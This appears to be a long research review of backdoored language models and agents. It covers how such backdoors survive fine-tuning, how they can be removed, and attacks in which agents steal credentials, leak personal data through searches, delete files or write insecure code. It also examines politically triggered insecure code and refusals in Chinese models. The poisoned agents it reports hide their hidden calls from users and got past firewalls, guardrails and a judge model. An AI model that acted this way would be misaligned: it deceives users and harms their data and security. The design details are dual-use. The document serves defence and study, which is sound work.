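Many firms fine-tune a downloaded model on their own work, but this may not erase a backdoor. Their examples are all ordinary prompts, so fine-tuning affects only the first of the two sums in the formula for the attacker's training, and no example penalises the payload. The backdoor weakens only if the changes for ordinary prompts happen to disturb the weights that it also depends on.

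Zhan and colleagues measured how much further training weakens a hidden behaviour in agents that fix software bugs. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that sends a file of passwords to the attacker. At first, the trigger worked every time in all three models, which had 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless tasks, it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time, respectively. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for fixing bugs then barely changed these rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the researchers put the trigger near the start of the task instead, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning.

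Even after the success rate falls from 100% to 7%, an attacker who can place the trigger in many files needs to succeed only once. If each encounter has an independent 7% chance of success, 20 encounters give the attacker a 77% chance of getting the passwords. The firm would also see no warning, since none of the 100 test inputs without the trigger set off the payload. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who prepares the backdoor for later training can raise its survival rate in the middle model from 20% to 74%.

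Results for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals are less consistent. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on safety data, the backdoors worked only 1% to 3% of the time in two Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models, but more than half the time in two Llama models. A deployer therefore can't assume that a remedy that works on one model will work on another.

Researchers have therefore developed methods specifically to remove backdoors. The main weakness of adversarial training is that trainers can't show the model a trigger they don't know. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) addresses this by working on the model's activations, which any trigger must change to have an effect. The method searches for small changes to the activations that make the model answer harmfully, then trains the model to answer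 well despite them.

The paper tests this on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. In one of the five, the answers to triggered prompts scored −12.9 at first. Ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers raised this only to −8.7, and adding the new method raised it to 2.7. In another model, the ordinary training made the backdoor stronger.

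Neuron pruning removes the parts of the network that the backdoor uses. Li and colleagues use software to search for short strings that make the model comply with harmful requests. These strings usually look nothing like the real trigger, but they work about as well. They then look for neurons, the small units that make up each layer, that become much more active or change sign when such a string is present. They turn these neurons, about 0.1% of the total, almost completely down. This cut the average attack success rate across five models from 65% to 2.9%. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the trigger still worked 7% of the time.

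Chen and colleagues call their approach knowledge dilution. They train a clean model on a small amount of trustworthy data and blend its weights with those of the suspect model. They also add harmless explanations of key words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Iwahana and colleagues noticed that different triggers with the same payload change a model's activations in similar ways. In their dummy backdoor method, they therefore plant a second backdoor with a trigger they know, then train the model to ignore that trigger. This tends to disable the unknown backdoor as well. Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for models with seven or eight billion weights.

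The methods compare as follows. The figures come from different models and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Success of the trigger before and after | Effect on ordinary ability | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, three coding agents | 100% to 7–20% | Better in two models, slightly worse in one | Clean examples of the task |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B | 84%, 93%, 78% to 58%, 88%, 24% | Slightly better | Examples of refusals |
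| Latent adversarial training | Safety scores only, with large gains | Under one percentage point lower on a knowledge test | A rough idea of the payload |
| Neuron pruning, five models | 65% to 2.9% on average | About 97% kept | A payload that switches off refusals |
| Knowledge dilution | Cut by up to 98% | Little change | The original base model and some clean training data |
| Dummy backdoor, three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B | 84%, 93%, 78% to 1%, 7%, 2% | Slightly better, but about a tenth worse on a Mistral model | The type of payload |

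These methods can work well without making the model much worse. In contrast, an older method that Iwahana and colleagues also tried cut a backdoor's success rate to 8% but lowered the model's quality score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of ten.

The last column of the table shows the problem for a deployer. Chen and colleagues considered a firm that gives its own clean model to an outside company for fine-tuning and gets a suspect one back. The firm still has the original and can blend it with the suspect model. Someone who downloads a model from an untrusted developer has neither a clean original nor a clean part of the training data.

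The other three methods depend on knowing roughly what the payload is, and their main tests all used backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues tested a wrong guess by planting a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, while the real backdoor switched off refusals. The real trigger's success rate fell from 80% to 62% in a Llama model and from 83% to 48% in a Qwen model, but stayed at about 83% in a Mistral model. The software company with the coding agent would have to guess whether it faced stolen keys, insecure code, deleted backups or something else. It could plant a dummy backdoor for each, as Iwahana and colleagues suggest, but they describe the range of possible payloads as "essentially unbounded" and warn that planting several dummies could take more resources and make the model worse.

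The largest model in any of these removal tests had 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, forty times as many. Nobody knows whether the methods would work as well at that size, and the Sleeper Agents results give some reason to expect they would not. Few of the firms that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro could also afford to retrain it.

Even a firm that could afford the retraining couldn't check whether it worked. The researchers could measure attack success before and after retraining because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A deployer who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. If the retrained model passes every test, a backdoor may have been removed, may still work 7% of the time, or may never have existed.

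## What can a backdoored model do when it acts as an agent?

A deployer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still work out how much damage one could do, which depends mostly on the model's tools. A harmful sentence, such as one in the law firm's summaries, does damage only if a reader believes it, but a harmful tool call takes effect when the agent program runs it. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kerkoporta* that the program often runs such calls with the user's permissions, in which case a backdoored agent could read, change or delete anything the user can.

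### What a model needs in order to leak data

To send data out secretly, a backdoored model needs more than a trigger in its input. The deployment also has to meet four conditions at the same time. The law firm's summariser and the software company's coding agent compare as follows:

| Condition | Law firm's summariser | Software company's coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| A secret within reach | Yes: contracts and letters | Yes: source code, passwords and keys |
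| A tool that can send data | No: it has no tools | Yes: a shell |
| A route out | No: the server has no network connection | Yes: internet access |
| No effective check on the call | There are no calls to check | Yes: the program runs calls without review |

The software company meets all four conditions, but the law firm meets only the first, so a backdoor can't send the firm's contracts to anyone. Matsuoka likewise notes that a model on an isolated network can't "phone home", even if its weights are malicious.

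The law firm still has to worry about what the summaries contain. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) warns of a similar problem in software, where a backdoored model could describe harmful code as harmless when the code contains the trigger. A reviewer who read only the description would approve the code.

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) tested what a backdoored model does when it lacks a shell, a secret or a network connection. They altered a Qwen model with eight billion weights so that, at the start of any conversation in which it had a shell, it would look for a secret and send it out. Because the shell was the trigger, the attacker didn't need to get a special phrase into the prompt. The researchers ran the model in nine set-ups with five formats for tool calls, and it behaved as expected in all 45 combinations. When it had a shell, a fake secret and a network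 connection, it sent the secret. If there was no secret, the command ran but sent nothing, and if there was no network, nothing left the machine. Without a shell, the model just answered the user's question.

The model sent the secret in all 20 trials in which the researchers added system prompts forbidding it to run commands on its own initiative. In ten more trials, they asked the model what it had run, and its answers never mentioned the command. An instruction in the prompt is only input to the same weights, whereas a check in the agent program can block the command.

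A firewall that dropped nearly all traffic wasn't enough either. In five of six tool-call formats, the model still sent the secret out through a service the firewall had left open. When the researchers limited that service to approved destinations, the model still tried to send the secret, but the attacker didn't receive it.

A tester who tried this model in an ordinary chat window would have seen a normal assistant. The same could happen at the law firm. Suppose the firm runs the summariser safely for a year, then connects an email tool to send summaries to clients. The weights haven't changed, but the model can now send data outside the firm. The year of good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do with that ability.

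### SilentCall

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) is the most thorough public study of a data-stealing agent. It covers the case of a publisher who releases a useful agent that starts stealing credentials on a certain date. The study used two small Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion weights. The trigger was a date in 2026 in the system prompt, much like the year in the Sleeper Agents study. The payload was an extra tool call that sent the machine's stored credentials to the attacker.

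The training data consisted of software-engineering conversations in matched pairs. The two versions of a conversation were the same, except that one had a date in 2026 and contained the extra call. The researchers also trained a clean reference model on only the harmless versions, so that they could separate the effects of the poison from those of ordinary fine-tuning. They then tested each model on 1,000 requests with the trigger and the same 1,000 without it:

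| Model | Correct tool call, no trigger | Hidden call, no trigger | Hidden call, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, clean reference | 87.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion weights, poisoned | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| 8 billion weights, clean reference | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 8 billion weights, poisoned | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% |

The researchers also trained each poisoned model further with two kinds of reinforcement learning. The attack success rate stayed between 99.6% and 99.9% across all six versions, and the hidden call appeared on at most 0.6% of requests without the trigger. Their earlier method, from *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), relied on a second stage of reinforcement learning, but the newer results suggest that an attacker can skip it.

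The user would have had little reason to notice. Between 95% and 97% of the hidden calls came alongside the call that the user's task needed, so the work still got done. At standard settings, where the software always picks the most likely next token, none of the models' replies mentioned the hidden call. When the researchers showed the original Qwen models a conversation in which the same call had already run, these models mentioned it in over 90% of their replies, so the omission came from the poisoned training.

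The researchers never rewarded the models for hiding anything. They had copied the replies in the poisoned conversations from the harmless versions, which contained no call and so didn't mention one. The models learned to make the call and then write the usual reply. When the software picked tokens more randomly, a few replies mentioned the call, but the average was always below 0.4%.

Users can't rely on an agent's summary to learn what it did, because the same weights produce the summary and the tool calls. The agent program's log is better evidence. Pallakonda and colleagues argue that users approve each call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the agent keeps getting things right. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

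Poisoning did little visible harm to the models' other abilities. On 18 standard tests, the poisoned versions of the larger model scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original on average. The smaller model's average fell by about six points after poisoning, but it fell by seven in the version fine-tuned without poisoned data, so the drop came from fine-tuning rather than the poison.

### How much poison SilentCall needed

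Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to install a simple backdoor, but they didn't establish whether a more complicated payload would take more. To test this for SilentCall, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of harmless ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the trigger worked at least 90% of the time.

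The backdoor never took hold in runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in the work on simpler backdoors, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor took hold in 22 of 48 runs where 25–35% of the examples were poisoned, but in only 6 of 17 runs where 35–45% were. Adding clean data therefore wouldn't reliably protect a developer who had collected enough poisoned examples.

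These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 250 documents, which went into pretraining, but they suggest that an outsider would need more than a handful of web pages to plant a working tool call. A publisher who controls the training data could add a thousand examples with little difficulty.

Too many poisoned examples caused a different problem for the attacker. When they outnumbered the harmless examples, the model often learned to make the hidden call regardless of the date. Of the 27 backdoored models trained on such data, only 7 did not make the hidden call on at least 98% of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 when the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the harmless ones. With the fewest harmless examples, the typical backdoored model made the hidden call on 94% of ordinary requests, which would expose the backdoor almost immediately.

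How reliably the trigger worked also depended on chance. Four runs used the same amount of data and differed only in their random starting point. They ended with almost the same training loss, but the trigger worked 23% of the time in one and 99.7% in another. A careful publisher could test several runs and release the one with the most reliable trigger. Someone who unknowingly fine-tuned a model on poisoned data couldn't tell from the loss whether the model had learned the backdoor.

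### Four attempts to detect SilentCall

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of catching their own backdoor. Three worked, although each needed something that a deployer may not have.

The runtime monitor checks each tool call instead of examining the model. Before the agent program runs a call, a small classifier rates it as safe, warning or critical. If the rating is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. For example, sending credentials to an outside address might be reasonable if the user asked to back them up there, but not if the user asked for a bug fix.

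The test used 10,007 tool calls, of which 3,181 were the hidden call. The classifier caught all 3,181 but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate calls. Adding the second model kept detection at 100% and cut the false-positive rate to 1.73%. At that rate, the monitor would block eight or nine calls a day for an agent that makes 500 legitimate ones. The monitor added about half a second per call on average. The delay would probably be shorter in normal use, because nearly a third of the test calls were malicious and all of those went to the slower second model.

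The 100% figure shows only that the monitor consistently recognises one payload, because every malicious call was the same command placed in different conversations. The payload was also fairly blatant, because it sent the credentials to an address containing "exfil", short for exfiltration. The classifier hadn't seen that address in training, but a real attacker would choose a less obvious name.

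The choice of judge also matters. A smaller judge model let through two hidden calls that the classifier had correctly flagged. In both conversations, the user had asked about credentials for cloud storage, and the theft looked like part of the task. The smaller model's output described one of the thefts as "a reasonable, proportionate intermediate step".

The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At high temperatures, a model makes more mistakes, and a backdoored model sometimes produces its payload without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models made the hidden call on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests. The clean reference models never made it in 12,000 high-temperature trials.

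Anyone with the weights can run this test without knowing the trigger. But the researchers knew what the payload looked like and searched the outputs for it. A deployer would have to recognise an unfamiliar harmful call among the other odd outputs a model produces at high temperature. The researchers suggest using their classifier for this, but they haven't tested it on other payloads. Reinforcement learning did little for the attack at standard settings, but it also made these slips somewhat rarer.

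**Comparing the weights.** Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights, so the audit looks for a larger change than harmless training would cause. For each block of weights, the researchers calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two sets of numbers are. If F(w) is the share of weights with a value of w or less, then:

D = the largest value of |F_suspect(w) − F_base(w)| over all w

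D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution of values and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the smaller Qwen model, the largest D for any block was 0.0030 after clean training and 0.0067 after poisoned training. In the larger one, the figures were 0.0280 and 0.0410. The poisoned models had also changed more than the clean ones after equal numbers of steps, so the gap wasn't due only to their longer training, which ran for about twice as many steps.

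The 0.0067 means little without the clean model's 0.0030 for comparison. To get a number like that, an auditor needs the base model and has to train a clean reference with the same method on similar data. Pallakonda and colleagues think a site that hosts models could do this, but ordinary users could not. Publishers can also misdescribe how they trained a model, and the researchers don't know how inaccurate the description can be before the comparison stops working. They trained only one clean reference of each size, so they couldn't measure how much the result varies by chance. As with BadSeek, the comparison may not help if the original developer planted the backdoor.

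The fourth approach, **running alignment benchmarks**, failed. The researchers used four standard tests of truthfulness, social bias and excessive refusals. On the truthfulness test, the poisoned version of the larger model scored 55.6 and the clean reference 55.3. On the test for excessive refusals, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones. The larger model's score dropped by nearly eight points on one bias test, but the smaller model showed no similar drop, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance. These tests measure a model's normal behavior, and a backdoored model normally behaves well without the trigger.

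### Stealing personal data through a search

SilentCall takes credentials, and its hidden call looks suspicious to anyone who reads it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) describes a less obvious attack. Many assistants can search the web and store facts about their users, such as names, locations and earlier conversations. Zhang and Pei trained models to look up those facts and hide them in what looked like a search request to a documentation source, but the server belonged to the attacker.

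The triggers were words that the intended victims would use anyway. For people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, one trigger was the drug name "donepezil". For people who stream video games, the trigger could be a question that mentions both "OBS" and "Twitch", a popular streaming program and website. A carer who asks about the drug's side effects gets a useful answer, while the assistant sends the carer's name and email address to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to contact the victim or plant a document.

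Zhang and Pei tested this on models from Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI with 7 to 20 billion weights. Each trigger used one to five words. The attack worked on 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered questions, depending on the model, subject and number of words. Single-word triggers also set off the payload on about 1% of general questions. For triggers of two or more words, the rate was 0.3% or less. The altered models scored less than 1% below the originals on a standard conversation test.

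They also tried two commercial-style safeguards, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, which they set up to filter the text that comes back from searches. Neither one checked the outgoing request, which contained the stolen data, so the attacker already had the data before there was any returned text to filter.

The attacker's server can reply with text that leads the assistant to ask the user for more information, and the filters did have some effect on these replies. When the text openly asked for the user's location and internet provider, only 40% of the replies got past the search ranking and NeMo Guardrails, and 27% got past the ranking and LLM Guard. Zhang and Pei then trained another model to turn the request into a hint, such as a remark that connection speeds vary by provider and region. With the hint, 87% got past the ranking and NeMo Guardrails, and 81% got past the ranking and LLM Guard.

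Zhang and Pei calculate that an attacker could collect about eight of ten personal details within five turns of conversation. This is a theoretical upper limit because it assumes that users answer every question and stay on the subject. If there is only a 50% chance of this continuing at each turn, the estimate drops to fewer than three.

The safeguards failed partly because they were in the wrong place. A monitor that checks each outgoing call would at least have access to the request, but it would have to detect personal data in an apparently normal search. Zhang and Pei recommend checking outgoing requests for such data and preventing the same agent from both reading private memory and contacting arbitrary servers. They didn't test either measure.

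### Damage other than theft

An attacker may want to destroy data or take control of a machine instead. Syros and colleagues tested three payloads in coding agents: deleting the user's working files, recording the user's commands and sending them to the attacker, and letting the attacker connect to the machine. Deletion doesn't require a secret to steal or a way to send data out, so an agent that can write files can delete them even on an isolated machine.

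Researchers planted the backdoors in two Qwen3.5 models, one with four billion weights and the other with nine billion. The trigger was a fixed string in the name or contents of a file. For example, a user might ask for a list of unfinished tasks in a project, and the agent would come across the trigger while searching the files. An attacker could therefore set off the backdoor by getting one file into a project that the agent reads.

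The researchers tested the models on five real open-source projects not used in training. With the larger amount of poisoned training data, the three payloads worked 84% to 95% of the time. With half as much, they worked 33% to 63% of the time, even though the same models had succeeded at least 86% of the time on tasks similar to their training data. A backdoor can therefore look reliable in its author's tests and still fail in many real projects.

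Changing the agent program also made a difference. The training examples came from Claude Code. In a comparison of three programs using one of the payloads, the attack worked as follows:

| Agent program | Model with 4 billion weights | Model with 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

The drop was largest for Codex, probably because it takes shell commands in a different form. An attacker can also limit a backdoor to one program on purpose. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models to run the payload only when both the trigger string and a tool that Claude Code offers were present. The payload worked 63% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one. When the researchers removed the tool or switched to Pi, it never worked. An auditor who tested either model in Pi would have missed the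 backdoor, even with the right trigger string.

Planting the backdoor made both models worse at coding, so the researchers trained them further on ordinary tasks. The smaller model then scored 35.6% on one coding test, compared with 31.0% for the original, and slightly lower than the original on another. The trigger still worked 96.2% of the time. The larger model still scored lower than its original on both tests, partly because it ran out of time more often. A buyer comparing scores might therefore choose the backdoored small model over the original, but probably wouldn't choose the backdoored large one.

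The backdoored models wrote about the trigger in their reasoning before they acted on it. When the researchers left this reasoning out of the training examples, the backdoors' success rate on the unfamiliar projects fell to 1% in the smaller model and 0% in the larger one. Anyone reading the reasoning could have caught these agents. But Syros and colleagues point to other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning looks harmless, so a lack of suspicious reasoning doesn't show that a model is safe.

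### Insecure code

A coding model can also do harm by writing code with a security hole, as one of the models in the Sleeper Agents study did. The attacker can use the hole later, so the model doesn't need to steal or delete anything itself.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives an example in which a phrase in the description of a function makes the model turn off certificate checks. When a program connects to a bank, it normally checks a certificate to confirm that the server belongs to the bank. Without this check, the program still works and passes ordinary tests of its features, but an attacker who controls part of the network can pose as the bank and read everything the program sends.

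This payload doesn't need any of the conditions for exfiltration. Even if the model runs on an isolated machine with no tools, a programmer could copy its code by hand into the company's product, including the security hole. The attack succeeds if the programmer accepts the code, reviewers miss the hole, and the attacker later finds a product that contains it. This could take months, and by then the company may not know which lines the model wrote.

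A monitor that checks tool calls would probably not help much, because an agent asked for a new function is supposed to write code to a file, and the harm is in the code itself. Human programmers also forget certificate checks, so even someone who finds the hole can't tell from the code whether it was deliberate. But the reviews and scanners that companies already use to find security holes in code written by people can also catch some of those in code written by a model.

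Hardware can have the same problem. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) describes an attack on models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. When a user requests a "security Verilog module", the word "security" triggers the model to produce a design that passes the usual tests of whether the chip does its job but contains a hidden flaw. This trigger is especially harmful because it targets the customers who care most about security. The flaw is also hard to fix once the chip has been made, whereas a company can usually update software.

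Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove this backdoor, just as it may not remove others, according to earlier work on code models described in *Securing Code Understanding* (2026).

### What nobody has yet seen

In the worst case that Matsuoka imagines, a company uses the same agent on its programmers' laptops, its build servers and its cloud accounts. An adapter or a shared memory that these agents use contains a dormant rule to delete whatever they can reach. Months later, an ordinary-looking email arrives with the trigger in it, and the agents that read it start to follow the rule. An agent that can only draft text does no damage, but one that manages the cloud accounts might delete the company's data and its backups. The machines fail together because their agents share the rule, whereas companies usually plan for one machine failing at a time.

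Researchers have demonstrated many of the parts of such an attack separately. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no documented case of a real attack that combined them all.

The experiments on data theft, deletion and remote access show only that these attacks are possible. The researchers used models with 4 to 20 billion weights that they had altered themselves, and the stolen data was fake. None of the studies found a released product leaking its users' data, and none tested a model close to the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

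## Has a released model been shown to contain a planted backdoor?

Nobody has publicly shown that a widely used model contains a planted backdoor. Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported in August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. Several later reports have raised suspicions, but none has shown that a developer planted a harmful behaviour. BadSeek does have a backdoor, but its maker published the model as a demonstration.

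No released model has been shown to contain a planted backdoor, but this is only mildly reassuring because a well-made backdoor is hard to notice. However, researchers have found released models that behave differently depending on the topic or the customer, and one that tried to send a file to a server in Beijing.

### Political censorship

The best-documented behaviour of this kind is censorship. In a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, models developed in China refused more of a set of 145 political questions than models developed elsewhere, and gave shorter and less accurate answers. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes a later test by Interpretic AI, a company that publishes modified versions of Qwen. Interpretic put the questions in Chinese to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and another language model judged 98 of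 the 113 answers on sensitive topics to be censored. After Interpretic edited the weights, the number fell to 4. Interpretic doesn't say which model judged the answers or whether a person checked the judgments, but such a large drop suggests that the censorship was in the weights and not in a filter on a server.

Censorship meets part of the definition of a backdoor. It depends on the topic, and developers have a legal reason to train it into their models. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid public AI services to generate content that incites subversion of the state. But the censorship isn't hidden, because anyone who asks a sensitive question can see the refusal. A more worrying possibility is that political topics also affect how a model performs unrelated tasks, such as writing code.

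### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test of this by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1 instead of using DeepSeek's app or paid service, so filters on DeepSeek's servers couldn't affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. They kept the tasks the same and changed the description of the customer in the system prompt, for example to "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 settings and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model then rated the security of each program from 1 to 5. A person also rated 85 of the programs, and the model was 91% accurate at judging whether code was vulnerable.

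With no trigger, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%".

Each setting produced 250 programs, so the comparison is between 68 vulnerable programs and about 48. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives:

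z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 2.2

Here 0.231 is the combined rate for both settings, and 0.769 is one minus that rate. If Tibet made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. The calculation is rough because five answers to the same task aren't fully independent.

For a single comparison, 3% would be fairly good evidence, but CrowdStrike had about 120 settings to compare with the plain prompt. Even if no trigger had any effect, about six settings would look significant at the usual 5% threshold, and three or four would show a gap as large as the one for Tibet. CrowdStrike reports that several triggers had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't say how many or mention any correction for the number of comparisons.

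The triggers that stood out are better evidence against chance. CrowdStrike names Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government. If the pattern were due to chance, the American retailer or the European carmaker on the list would have been just as likely to stand out. Mistakes by the rating model probably don't explain the pattern either, unless that model also judged code more harshly when the prompt was political.

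In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model for a website for a Uyghur group, using a prompt that combined several triggers. The site had a sign-up form and an admin page but never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the admin page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. CrowdStrike gives no count for the fan club, so the comparison is more an illustration than a measurement.

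DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes it wrote out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied that it couldn't help.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. Researchers named the effect in early 2025, after models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave hostile answers to ordinary questions. With DeepSeek-R1, the effect would run in the opposite direction, with insecure code as the side effect. Training the model to follow the party line might lead it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, which might make its code worse whenever such a word appears.

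CrowdStrike didn't test this explanation and says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. It found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so choosing a model built on an American one doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

### Booz Allen's tests with an American government customer

In May 2026 Booz Allen, a large contractor to the US government, tested four Chinese models and one American one. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) presents the results as a reason to keep Chinese models out of American government software.

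The technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, using eight coding tasks, 27 descriptions of the customer and up to 15 repeats. The table shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when the prompt described the customer as a US federal agency:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

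These percentages are changes in a combined score, which a few programs with many flaws could raise a lot. So +130% doesn't mean that more than twice as many of Qwen3-Coder's programs were vulnerable. Booz Allen doesn't give a margin of error or the number of runs behind each percentage, so we can't tell whether DeepSeek's +5% reflects a real increase or just chance. The rise for Qwen3-Coder is much larger, but its true size is just as uncertain.

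Only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs produced a vulnerability score, and Booz Allen attributes the missing scores to refusals. That averages fewer than eight scored runs for each pairing of the five models and 27 customers. The missing scores could also distort the comparison between customers. If a model refuses the simple tasks for one customer and the difficult tasks for another, their scored programs aren't comparable.

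Booz Allen writes that the models "did not generate backdoors", meaning that the code they wrote didn't contain something like a secret login for an attacker. The models' weights could still contain a backdoor, because an attacker could design one that makes a model write ordinary-looking security holes instead. The firm also writes that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

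One of its transcripts suggests a more mundane cause. When the researchers asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence software, the model wrote in its reasoning that its rules disallowed military work, then wrote the code anyway. The code was worse than usual and tried to load six software packages that don't exist. A model trained both to help and to refuse may perform poorly when the two kinds of training conflict. This is only one transcript, but anyone could test the idea by checking whether the worst code tends to follow such reasoning.

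The results for Kimi K2.5 are evidence against any explanation based on political training alone. Kimi refused politically sensitive requests much as the other Chinese models did, but its code for the US agency was no worse than its code for anyone else.

Booz Allen also paired requests about China with similar ones about Russia, such as requests for a tool to detect a Chinese hacking group and a tool to detect a Russian one. It says the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases. That doesn't fit its own chart of refusals on China-related tasks, where no model averages above 80%. The pairs are still good evidence that the refusals are political, but a refusal is visible to the user and does no hidden damage.

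The firm has a commercial interest in the subject. It calls for a ban on untrusted models in government and critical infrastructure, and it advertises its own investment in the tools needed to test them. Its results may still be right, but outsiders would find them hard to check because the appendix replaces parts of many prompts with placeholders.

### The October 2026 study of Qwen3-Coder

A later experiment, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026), measured the harm more directly. Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models to remove unwanted behaviour, repeatedly asked a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights for the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store private text. The researchers changed only the customer named in the system prompt.

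They then attacked each finished service with ready-made attacks from BaxBench, a public test of code security, and counted the service as exploitable if at least one attack worked. This is better evidence than a rating by a language model, because a successful attack leaves little doubt that the hole is real. They reported three gaps:

| Customers compared | Flaw | Share of services with the flaw | Relative increase |
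|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US defence contractors | At least one attack works | 59% and 70% | 19% |
| Neutral customer and Hong Kong democracy group | Any user can read everyone's private text | About a third and nearly half | 28% |
| Neutral customer and US defence contractor, both with security instructions | At least one attack works | 59% and 74% | 27% |

*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) led with the 19% figure. Without the underlying rates, a reader might not realise that most of the services written for the Chinese contractor were exploitable too. A company that used this model without testing its code would probably end up with exploitable services, whoever its customers were.

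The model wrote 190 services for each contractor. The calculation used above for CrowdStrike's figures gives about a 2.5% chance of a gap this large if the customer made no difference. That is decent evidence for one task, but the researchers had chosen this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of eleven. They had also picked customers at the political extremes. The study therefore doesn't show whether the effect occurs in ordinary programming, or how large it would be there.

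These results partly support Booz Allen's. Both studies found that Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure code for an American customer connected with the government, and the later one confirmed the security holes by exploiting them. But the effect in the later study was much smaller than +130%, and the studies compared different things. Booz Allen compared prompts that named a US agency with prompts that named no customer. The later study's closest comparison is between the US contractor and a neutral customer, where the reported gap appeared in prompts that also asked for secure code.

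Luria goes further and argues that the study proves the weakness is in the weights and comes from the model's political training. The claim about the weights is sound, because if you run fixed weights on your own machines and change only the customer's name, any consistent difference in the output must come from how those weights respond to the name. CrowdStrike had already shown that the weakness was in DeepSeek-R1's weights by running the raw model.

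The evidence for the second claim is a copy of the model that Hirundo trained to lose its political alignment. The three gaps were no longer statistically significant in that copy. This fits CrowdStrike's idea that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. However, further training can disturb a behaviour for reasons unrelated to its cause. In one attempt to repeat the Sleeper Agents experiments, teaching a model to talk like a pirate mostly removed its backdoor, even though the backdoor had nothing to do with pirate talk. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to give another copy the same amount of unrelated training and check whether the gaps disappeared there too.

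*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that in one of the additional comparisons, the modified copy still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as a response to the type of organisation, not the country. The same explanation might account for some of the original gap, since requests from a defence contractor and a football club differ in more than politics.

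Luria calls the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen findings "early evidence of backdoors", but neither company described its results that way. Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study cannot show whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. Hirundo also has a product to promote, and it offers the repaired model as a demonstration of its method. As of November 1, no outside group appeared to have repeated the study, and the Qwen team had not responded.

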